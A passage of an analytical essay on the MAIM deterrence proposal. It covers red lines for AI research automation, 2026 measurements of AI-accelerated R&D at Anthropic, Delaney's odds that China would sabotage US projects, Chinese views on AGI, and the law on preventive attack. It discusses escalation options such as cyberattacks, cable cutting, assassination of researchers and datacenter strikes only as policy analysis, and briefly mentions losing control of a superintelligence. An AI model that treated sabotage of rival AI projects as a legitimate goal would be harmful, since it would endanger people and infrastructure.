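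But months may not be enough. The government in the earlier example took nine months to respond, which would be too late to stop a six-month recursion. It could respond faster by preparing the attack in advance and agreeing beforehand on when to launch it, but then it would have less chance to catch a false alarm.

Abecassis also argued that an earlier line would leave more room for error whether recursion took weeks or years. A state that waits until its rival has deployed automated researchers is reacting as late as it can. The rival may already be using thousands of AI systems to write commercial software, which the proposal allows, and could reassign them to AI research without building anything new.

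Hendrycks and Khoja partly accepted this. They wrote that even if recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence to work as a red line, the transparency that MAIM calls for could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. The two sides therefore agree more than it seems about where the line might end up, but they disagree about the order of steps. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with a threat against recursion and use it to obtain the transparency that earlier lines need, while Abecassis would begin with things rivals can already see.

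He thought their order was circular. A state that needs inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the line can't demand them by threatening a maiming attack, because the threat won't be convincing until the inspections are in place. Abecassis saw one way out, which was to threaten targets other than the suspect project, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival became more transparent. He thought this would be unprecedented, that states would have reason to resist the blackmail, and that any transparency they gave under it would need careful checking.

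Another option is to treat a refusal of inspections as the trigger, since outsiders can see a government turn inspectors away even if they cannot see a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they treat a rival that hardens its project and rejects demands for transparency as having shown its intentions. But a state might then be threatened with attack for protecting trade secrets, so the rule would be tolerable only if inspections exposed very little sensitive information.

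### Could a vague red line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja also denied that deterrence needs precise lines. They agreed that a threat to respond to something as loose as "AGI" would be useless, but thought governments could start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far. They compared this with law, where courts manage with words like "reasonable". They consider tax law, which tries harder to avoid such words, especially fragile.

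There is a good argument for keeping the threshold vague, and it answers part of the worry about salami slicing. If a state announces that it will attack once AI does 80% of a rival's research, the rival can safely go to 79%, but a rival that knows only that the line is somewhere above 50% has a reason to stop sooner, or at least to slow down and ask.

The legal comparison is weaker than it looks because a court hears both sides before it decides what was reasonable, and people can learn what to expect from its past decisions. A government deciding whether to sabotage a datacenter would hear mostly from its own spies, and if the sabotage were covert, nobody else would learn what standard it had applied.

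Hendrycks and Khoja's other example, the American power grid, differs because everyone would notice the damage from an attack, even though the threat that protects the grid is vague about how much damage is too much. Similarly, Washington is vague about what it would do if China invaded Taiwan, but an invasion would be obvious. Vagueness about the response is much less of a problem than uncertainty about whether the forbidden act has happened, and with recursion a government could face both.

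### How close was AI research to the line in 2026?

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described an intelligence recursion as "distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D." That distinction seemed fairly clear at the time, but a year later it was much harder to draw.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an index of how far Claude had automated its research and development. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 explained how the company arrived at the figure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic used a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, or "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction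 while people supervise.

Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then looked into how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of "collaborates" or higher, but none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

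OpenAI also said in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

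Both companies were reporting on themselves, and Anthropic's own model did the grading, which could bias the numbers in either direction. A company preparing to go public, as Anthropic was, might want to look advanced, while one worried about regulation might want to look cautious. Under a working MAIM regime, the second motive would be much stronger, because a company would be unlikely to volunteer a figure that might provoke an attack.

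If full autonomy is the line, neither company had crossed it. But a project could get very close to superintelligence without crossing it. Suppose a project starts three years of ordinary progress away from superintelligence, and AI does some share of the research almost instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then runs 1/(1 − share) times as fast as before.

| Share of research done by AI | Speed of the project | Time to superintelligence |
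|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | About 27 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 18 months |
| 75% | 4 times | 9 months |
| 90% | 10 times | Under 4 months |
| 99% | 100 times | About 11 days |

A government that needs nine months to respond would have to start when AI was doing no more than 75% of the work. By 99%, the project would be days from superintelligence, but a lawyer could still argue that it wasn't fully autonomous. A developer could also keep a few people in charge of approving plans so that the project wouldn't count as fully autonomous.

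The table exaggerates the speeds, because experiments take time and chips no matter who designs them, and AI does not finish its share instantly. It also holds each share fixed, when in practice the share would keep rising. Even with these simplifications, the general point holds that most of the acceleration can come before AI replaces the last human researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking, in METR's view, how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

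### Could the line be a speed instead?

A better line might therefore be how much AI is speeding up progress, since that determines how long rivals have to respond. The best outside estimate came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed about eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

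This doesn't match the table very well. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the project would be only 1.35 times as fast. If model progress roughly tracks research speed, much of AI's contribution must have come from helping with work that people still led. The share of work that AI leads would then be a poor measure of a project's speed, and an official who watched only that share would have underestimated the speed-up.

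Estimates of the speed-up varied with the method. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included models that the company had not yet released. A rival that could test only released models would get the lower figure, and get it late. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

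Governments that agreed to treat a doubling of research speed as the red line could still disagree about whether a company had crossed it. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic and METR were working from the same internal figures and had no quarrel with each other, whereas Washington and Beijing would be working from different figures.

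METR's work also tested, in a small way, the kind of transparency that Hendrycks and Khoja are counting on. An outside body saw sensitive data and published its conclusions, much as an inspector might report only whether a project complies. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drove the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that withholding this information made METR's work harder to check.

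Hostile governments would want to hide their methods from each other even more than competing companies do. They might agree to let an inspector they both trusted report a single number. Even then, Washington would have to apply any line it drew to American companies, at least one of which was openly planning to build an automated researcher. METR spent eleven weeks inside a cooperative company, but its range of 1.3 to 3 would not have settled whether the company had crossed a line at 2.

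## Would China strike, and would the United States back down?

Two governments that had agreed on a red line, and could see when a rival crossed it, would still have decisions to make. One would have to decide to attack, and the other would have to decide to stop. Delaney put rough odds on those decisions in his December 2025 review. He gave each of his three premises a probability, assuming that the ones before it hold:

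1. China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally (70%).
2. China will respond with sabotage (60%).
3. The United States will back down (60%).

He collected the strongest arguments on each side, mostly from the earlier exchanges between the proposal's authors and their critics, and doesn't endorse all of them. The percentages are his own judgement.

### Would one country gain a decisive lead?

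Delaney would count China as almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party lost power or the country stopped being a great power. The gap between the two countries' AI determines whether Beijing should expect this. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China would lose little by reaching superintelligence a week later.

Wildeford and Delaney doubted in April 2025 that a large gap would open between the United States and China. They estimated that China was only about six months behind, and noted that the United States had led since 2022 without suddenly pulling far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that an intelligence recursion could turn a short lead into a lasting one. They quoted Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and cited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had talked about doing a decade's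 worth of research in a year or a month. Both men run companies that gain if investors believe this, but Hendrycks and Khoja argued that governments can't base their security on the assumption that the companies are wrong.

To see how the gap could widen, suppose the leader is six months ahead when it starts a recursion that makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same starting point six months later, the leader will have made five years' worth of ordinary progress.

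The lead may not last. If progress hits a ceiling after three years' worth of research, perhaps for lack of chips, the leader gets there in under four months and the rival catches up six months later. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use those six months to hold the rival back. Delaney thinks it might, by interfering with the rival's AI development and building an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. So Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to the claim that a six-month gap is harmless, but the lead would last only if the ceiling were distant or the leader were willing to act quickly.

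China could also steal the leading model, which Wildeford and Delaney thought would keep it competitive. The theft might help less than they suggested, because China has far fewer chips to run the model on. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

Delaney doubts the first premise mainly because of nuclear weapons. A government can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, so that no cyberattack reaches them. He thinks that even an attack by swarms of tiny drones, setting off explosions to jam missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable for retaliation. A country could then be years behind in AI and still be too dangerous to conquer. Nuclear weapons would not protect China from a superintelligence that its makers had lost control of, which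 Delaney counts as another way China could end up disempowered.

Some specialists on China also doubt that the first country to reach AGI would dominate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a state would still have to convert AGI into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* likewise questions whether reaching AGI first brings a permanent advantage. These arguments are stronger for human-level AI than for superintelligence, which could presumably do much of the conversion itself.

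### Would Beijing grasp the danger in time?

China would act only if it believed the danger was real. Wildeford and Delaney thought it might not, because a government would need to be very confident about an unproven technology before it risked a war. Abecassis had a similar worry. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on its datacenters, since this is their job even when little is at stake. They added that many American analysts already know the argument for MAIM, and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert.

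The first part of this reply is convincing, but it mostly concerns preparation. Spies and hackers can prepare even if no one in the leadership believes in superintelligence. An attack serious enough to stop an American project would need the leadership's approval, and the argument rests on an assumption at that point.

Delaney expects Beijing to follow American AI closely and progress to be slow enough that Beijing will notice it. He thinks predicting what the technology will do is much harder than tracking it. He notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be working on other designs when the Americans reach superintelligence.

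Readers of Delaney's original post disagreed with him in both directions. One put the first premise at 90%, because criminals and hostile states will soon use AI for hacking or biological weapons, and Beijing will learn from the attacks to take AI seriously. The same reader offered a counterexample, saying that Soviet leaders made biological weapons a strategic priority only in the late 1970s, because Stalin had endorsed a false theory of genetics that held the work back for decades. Another reader thought 70% was much too high, arguing that elderly party officials would find the idea outlandish, that technology bosses could always assure them China was only slightly behind, and that a sensible member of the Politburo wouldn't expect Washington to overthrow the party anyway.

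### What Chinese writers have said

In a TIME essay, Hendrycks and his co-authors expected that Xi Jinping would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power was imminent. Published Chinese writing gives this some support, though less than a reader of the essay might expect.

China's official policy offers little evidence that it would strike to stop a rival's AI project. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes in a Tsinghua University collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026), that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He describes a policy of spreading AI through the economy instead of betting everything on the most advanced models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, also told a US House committee in April 2026 that China was taking a different approach,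 although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. The Center for a New American Security says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the goal that it is in Silicon Valley.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disagrees, and calls AGI a top-priority project of the party's technology planners. Part of the dispute is about translation, because the usual Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Chinese and English terms are used interchangeably in the thousands of Chinese documents its team has studied, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. This supports Jamestown's reading of the term, but it doesn't show whether Chinese leaders fear a superintelligence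 in American hands, as the first premise requires.

In January 2025, two months before the MAIM paper, the Chinese military's official newspaper printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article by two scholars at the National Defense University. Rong and Hu (2025) argued that AGI would favour the attacker so much that striking first would become the best defence, which would make war more likely. They told readers to guard against an adversary's surprise strike with AGI, and asked whether humans could control an AI more capable than themselves. Hu, a former major general, designed the military's first large-scale computer wargame.

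Their reasoning resembles the fear behind MAIM, but they were writing about war between armies equipped with AGI and did not discuss disabling an American AI project before it succeeded. The article seems to have had little follow-up. According to its English translator, Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models. Public sources may miss a lot, however. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a state-led Chinese push for AGI, but acknowledged that he had no insight into the defence sector.

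Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same collection as Lu, worries that if AI helped the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, the weaker side could face a "use it or lose it" dilemma. Hendrycks described the same danger when he imagined sensors that make the oceans transparent. Qi recommends restraint and communication, including a hotline for checking whether an AI-related anomaly was real, faked or spreading, with the question of blame left for later. A government engaged in covert sabotage would have to lie on such a hotline or stay silent.

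Chinese scientists have spoken more openly about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao on "existential risks" from AI, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, Zeng explained to a People's Daily commentator why safety should come first. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own.

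Chinese institutes also read the American debate. Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) discusses a RAND report on AGI strategy, which makes it more plausible that Chinese analysts are as alert as Hendrycks and Khoja assume. But awareness of the debate doesn't show that the people who would order an attack accept the argument for MAIM.

### What China might do

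The documented Chinese actions against American AI fall well short of a maiming attack. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank hawkish on China, cites an OpenAI report that people working on Beijing's behalf ran covert campaigns to influence the American debate about AI. Industry groups go further and claim that China is fuelling local opposition to datacenters. Opponents told Axios, for its *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), that the opposition is home-grown and the industry is using China as a bogeyman.

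One reported incident was closer to sabotage. The 2025 study of American datacenter security that TIME covered mentions an attack on a single component that would have shut down a whole AI datacenter for months if it had worked. The information came from officials and datacenter operators, and TIME's article doesn't name an attacker.

Delaney's strongest reason to expect Chinese sabotage is that few things matter more to a government than its own survival, and Beijing wouldn't trust Washington with overwhelming power. The United States could promise not to use that power, but once it had it, nobody could enforce the promise. Delaney suggests that Washington could build a rule into its AI systems forbidding them to help overthrow foreign governments or to allow successor systems without the same rule, but he doubts it would limit itself that much.

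He also gives reasons for China to hold back. It might expect to catch up without attacking anyone. It would fear retaliation, especially for missile strikes, because the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Governments already treat cyberattacks as normal, but bombing a rival's civilian datacenters is far outside the accepted rules.

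That last barrier may have weakened since he wrote. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, an article about Stokes's report, mentions that Iran hit Amazon's datacenters with missiles and knocked some American military capabilities offline. But Iran was not trying to prevent superintelligence, and it has no nuclear weapons to deter Washington.

Delaney lists possible attacks in rising order of severity, and expects each to be much less likely than the one before:

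- cyberattacks on training runs and datacenters;
- deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections;
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers;
- conventional missile strikes;
- nuclear strikes, first on AI infrastructure and then high in the atmosphere.

Delaney's requirement that sabotage delay American AI by at least six months makes the second premise harder to satisfy, because the attacks China is most likely to try are the least likely to cause that much delay. The reader who put the first premise at 90% thought China almost certain to use low-level sabotage (95%) but unlikely to go as far as direct strikes (20%). *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay built on a quantitative model, estimates that even extensive attacks on a country's computing power would delay its AI development by only one to five years, and by less if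 the government took over the surviving chips. That is well over Delaney's six months, but it would take the kinds of attack he thinks China is reluctant to make.

He settles on 60% because he sees a strong strategic motive but is unsure whether officials could bring themselves to act on it. He thinks a war over Taiwan would make acting easier, since further attacks on American soil would then seem less outlandish.

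### Would the United States stop?

Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage over China, and that the government would still be accountable enough to voters for this to matter. Both countries could also get most of what they want from a settlement in which neither dominates. He expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would also be frightened enough to accept limits on its own AI. If it instead sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate.

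National pride could prevent a deal. Wildeford and Delaney warned that American politicians could portray negotiating under threat as giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggested that Washington could get around this by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. American leaders might also think China was bluffing, since it has a long record of "final warnings" that came to little. A gradual series of attacks would help convince them otherwise.

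*Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects rivals to race rather than hold back. If the first country to reach AGI gains an enormous advantage, each side may deploy a system it knows to be unsafe because it is more afraid of the other side deploying first. The United States could then see a cyberattack on one of its training runs as proof that China was close, and as a reason to speed up.

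The United States might also avoid both yielding and going to war. Delaney's reader thought the easiest response would be to continue or step up existing cyber operations, because this would give hawks a way to hit back without missiles. The reader expected several years of this, with both countries still making progress, until training became cheap enough to hide. The reader said that, at current rates of improvement, a billion-dollar training run would cost about four million dollars five years later. On this view, sabotage delays superintelligence by a few years at most, and then the race resumes in secret.

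Stokes's report discussed American attacks on Chinese AGI, so it offers some evidence of how China would react to one. He thought cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that missiles and bombs carried the greatest risk of escalation. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, likened talk of such strikes to terrorism and promised that China "will not let this fantasy succeed". Newspapers often sound fiercer than governments act, but the commentary is a poor sign for a deterrence regime that needs both countries to see sabotage as a warning and respond by slowing down.

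### How the doubts add up

Delaney multiplies the probabilities of the three premises, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, to get about a 25% chance that all three hold. The whole prediction can therefore be unlikely even when each premise seems more likely than not. If each premise were 80% likely, the chance that all three hold would still be only about 51%.

Delaney's numbers also show where the prediction would fail.

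| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to be disempowered | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't sabotage effectively | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China sabotages effectively and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | About 17% |
| China sabotages effectively and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | About 25% |

The third row is the most worrying. It could mean a world war, or American projects moving underground while the two countries attack each other's networks. Unlike in the first two rows, where MAIM never appears, the attacks happen but don't produce restraint. By Delaney's figures, this outcome follows two in five effective sabotage campaigns.

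The total depends heavily on what counts as sabotage. If low-level attacks are enough, the reader's estimates, which include a 70% chance that the United States would not escalate severely, give about 60%. If only the most extreme attacks count, the same multiplication gives about 13%, although the reader's own figure was 17%. The low-level case is more likely, and it would mean a long cyber conflict that might not slow anyone down much.

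Delaney's 25% also omits the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which deterrence works without any sabotage. He points out that if Washington expected China to strike and expected to back down itself, it might never race in the first place. But his second premise requires attacks that actually cause a delay, so this outcome would count as a failure in his calculation. In another way the figure is generous, because he describes it as the chance of slowing AI by at least six months. That is much easier to bring about than his conclusion, that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. He treats it as a further question whether the regime would survive for the years or decades that safe development might take.

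## Does arguing publicly for sabotage make preventive attack more acceptable?

Some critics worried that the argument for MAIM could itself affect what governments decide. If prominent people publicly recommend threatening sabotage, officials and voters might come to see sabotage as legitimate, and governments might then attack on weaker grounds than before. But people might reject the argument, or governments might accept it in principle and still hold back for fear of retaliation.

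Rehman and colleagues objected to the nature of the threat, calling it "unilateral and coercive". The LessWrong moderator objected that the paper presented what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted as inevitable. The moderator had seen the same pattern in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a US government project to build superintelligence. An official who believes that rivals will certainly attack his country's datacenters has a reason to prepare attacks on theirs, so the forecast could help bring about the sabotage it predicts even if nobody came to think that sabotage was right.

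Mazarr goes further and treats MAIM as a threat of preventive war. He calls it a "hyperactive" version of mutual assured destruction. In his account, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would mean "the institutionalization of such strikes". If he is right, preventive attack could remain more acceptable after the debate over MAIM ends, because governments that adopt a policy write plans and train units that their successors inherit.

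### What the authors wrote

Whether Hendrycks and colleagues advocated preventive attack depends partly on the version of their paper. Hendrycks wrote in his LessWrong summary that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", whereas the same passage in the preprint says that states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

The second wording describes a threat instead of an attack. It also covers fewer targets, because all rival AI projects are competing, even those that only make chatbots, but far fewer are destabilising. However, the preprint's abstract kept the phrase "preventive sabotage", and Mazarr quotes a passage in which states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja summarised the paper as arguing that capable nations would probably threaten to pre-emptively sabotage any project they saw as an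 imminent threat to their survival.

The differences don't reveal anyone's motives, but they make the paper easy to quote for different purposes. The opinion piece in Common Dreams treated the forecast of sabotage as an established finding but did not suggest attacking datacenters. The idea that sabotage will happen seems to have spread more easily than the idea that it would be justified.

### Self-defence and changing norms

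Hendrycks and Khoja replied that Rehman and colleagues' criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argued that the state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that its bid could be considered an act of war. In their view, a rival that threatens to sabotage the project is trying to keep some balance of power. They thought the threat could be proportionate because a successful bid might undo mutual assured destruction, which now deters governments from mass killing. They added that even that state's allies would have good reason for grave concern, since a loss of control over the AI would endanger them too.

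They concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change once national security experts understand what is at stake, and write that norms "should shift" towards more vigilance about superintelligence and more acceptance of efforts to disrupt it. In their view, governments would then find it easy to justify sabotage at home and abroad. They compare this shift to the acceptance of mutual assured destruction, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930.

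So they, like their critics, expect sabotage to become more acceptable. But they attribute this to the danger of the technology rather than to anyone's advocacy, and they think the change would be good. The word "should" can express either a prediction or a recommendation, an ambiguity the moderator had complained about six months earlier.

The 1930 comparison gives them some support. Roman Kutuzov, writing for the investment news site Oninvest, recalls that the acronym MAD came from a critic, Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who thought it almost literally insane to base a policy on killing millions of people. Governments kept the policy anyway. But the norm that grew up around nuclear weapons permitted the threat of retaliation and not striking first, which people would have to accept under MAIM.

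The self-defence argument may also justify more than Hendrycks and Khoja want. They say in the same essay that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. If a bid for dominance by that route is an act of war, a hostile government could already claim a right to respond, and the leading companies are American. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a company's plans are not a state's bid for dominance. But under MAIM, each government would decide for itself when the plans of a rival's companies had become such a bid.

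### Where sabotage would fall in law

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read the article literally and think a state must wait until it is attacked. Many others accept a pre-emptive attack when the danger is imminent. They rely on a formula that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in 1841, after British forces had destroyed an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Under it, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

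A preventive attack, which targets a threat that may arise later, has much less support. In 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was still under construction. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted pre-emption against imminent attacks, but said that a state facing a more distant threat should take its case to the Security Council.

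Building a superintelligence is not an armed attack, and it would be hard to call it an imminent one. Even a government a week from building one would still have to develop weapons and decide to use them. The best legal argument for sabotage would be that the other states were about to lose their last chance to defend themselves. American and British officials have made a similar argument about terrorists. It still requires evidence that the rival intends to attack, not just that it wants to be the most powerful country in the world.

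The self-defence argument is even weaker if the fear is that the rival will lose control of its AI, because then nobody is planning an attack. This is so even though loss of control would endanger every country, including the saboteur's allies. States that break a rule of international law to avert a grave and imminent peril can separately plead necessity, but that plea can't excuse aggression.

States could carry out much of the escalation ladder without invoking Article 51. The table gives the most likely legal position for each rung, though states dispute several of these positions, especially on cyber operations.

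| Rung | Likely position in international law |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Generally not forbidden, although nearly every country punishes it as a crime |
| Covert sabotage that spoils a training run | Probably not a use of force, but possibly an unlawful intervention or a breach of sovereignty |
| Cyberattack that destroys equipment | Probably a use of force if the damage is comparable to that of a bomb |
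| Missile strike on a datacenter | A use of force, and probably an armed attack that entitles the victim to defend itself |
| Broader hostilities | A use of force that would be very hard to justify as proportionate |

The ladder suits the law quite well in one respect. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and a state that has tried milder measures first can better argue that it had no alternative. However, Article 51 also requires states to report their defensive measures to the Security Council immediately, which a government can't do if it wants to deny its sabotage.

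Threatening an attack instead of carrying it out doesn't avoid the legal problem either. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so would the threat to use it. A public threat to bomb a rival's datacenter would therefore need the same justification as the bombing. The law is unlikely to stop great powers that fear for their survival, but it would affect how allies and neutral countries responded. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that those countries would be easy to persuade.

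### The comparison with Iran

In September 2025, three months after American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Hendrycks and Khoja called MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". By the definitions used here, the bombing was closer to a preventive attack than a pre-emptive one, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and American intelligence agencies had said that March that it was not building one. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel.

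The reaction does suggest that norms can shift as they expect. The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid within two weeks, but it passed no resolution condemning the 2025 strikes, and Britain and Germany declined to criticise them. But Iran was a special case. It had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had declared it in breach of its inspection obligations the same month as the strikes. No treaty forbids building superintelligence, so a saboteur couldn't point to a broken promise. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

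The longer history is less encouraging for MAIM. The campaign against Iran's programme began with covert measures, including the Stuxnet worm and the assassination of nuclear scientists. It reached open bombing about fifteen years later, and by March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Although the war had other causes too, this history gives little support to the idea that a state can keep to the lower levels of escalation. A supporter who mainly wants time might answer that Iran still had no bomb after those fifteen years, and that the same delay for superintelligence would be very valuable.

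### Has it become easier to propose an attack?

If public advocacy were making sabotage more acceptable, proposals to attack datacenters should have caused less shock after March 2025 than before. Readers of Hendrycks's LessWrong post could use the hostile reaction to Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article as a comparison. One commenter thought that many people in AI policy would admit, if pressed, that force was appropriate in some AI scenarios, but kept quiet because they expected their colleagues to treat any mention of it as a gaffe.

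The commenter from Washington policy circles, who was puzzled by this taboo, had pointed to American threats to answer a cyberattack with force. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's proposal was different, because he wanted to use force against AI projects that had attacked nobody but were breaking an international ban. The distinction also applies to MAIM, since Hendrycks and colleagues were discussing force against a project that had not yet harmed anyone.

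The commenter who drew this distinction thought it was fine, in hindsight, that Yudkowsky had written the article. In 2023 people had worried that it would make everyone concerned with AI safety look bad. By 2025 so many different people had such concerns that each could argue for their own position without being held responsible for the others' views. This suggests the taboo was weakening before MAIM appeared, which makes it harder to attribute what came later to the paper.

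In August 2026 the proposal came from someone with much more standing in Washington. Jacob Stokes, a national security official under Obama, urged American agencies to plan for extreme measures against a Chinese AGI programme, up to bombing its datacenters. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, wrote as if Stokes considered AGI inevitable. According to the summary that his think tank, CNAS, published with the report, he makes no judgement about whether or when it will arrive. He also did not recommend bombing as a first choice, because he saw a risk of escalation.

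The press reacted much as it had in 2023. Wilkins sarcastically called it a "brilliant idea", and the German technology site WinFuture headlined its article *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), meaning "crazy proposal". The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, recorded the report as a hazard and said it was widely criticised as reckless. An AI system wrote that summary, which is not the OECD's official view, so it is weak evidence about opinion.

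Between 2023 and 2026, the people proposing attacks became more respectable, while the coverage remained hostile. Stokes wrote after Hendrycks and colleagues, but that doesn't show he was following them. Planning for military action against a dangerous foreign programme is ordinary work for a former security official, as the commenter from Washington would have predicted.

### Does a declared policy lead to more attacks?

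The second step in the causal claim is that legitimacy leads to action. The nearest precedent is the US National Security Strategy of September 2002, in which the Bush administration claimed the right to strike first against emerging threats. *Hitting First*, a scholarly book on the policy from the University of Pittsburgh Press, says that declaring it outright challenged "established rules of international conduct", raised problems with allies and demanded more of intelligence agencies. The declaration by itself did not produce agreement. Some people still saw the policy as a reckless break with the past, while others played down its novelty and called it a timely adaptation of the accepted right of pre-emptive self-defence, much as Hendrycks and Khoja later argued for sabotage.

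Morgan, Castillo and Mueller (2006) reported in a RAND research brief that the new emphasis on striking first would probably not bring an equally large change in how the United States used its military power. The brief accompanied *Striking First*, a monograph by Mueller, Castillo and colleagues. Karl Mueller, who worked on both, doubted that a doctrine of striking first would change much in general, but he still thought MAIM would be dangerous and later co-wrote the RAND critique of it.

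The record since 2002 mostly fits the brief's forecast. The United States invaded Iraq six months after publishing the strategy, but it had already been considering an invasion. It did not attack North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and could have devastated Seoul in response. The expected consequences of an attack seem to have mattered more than whether official policy allowed it.

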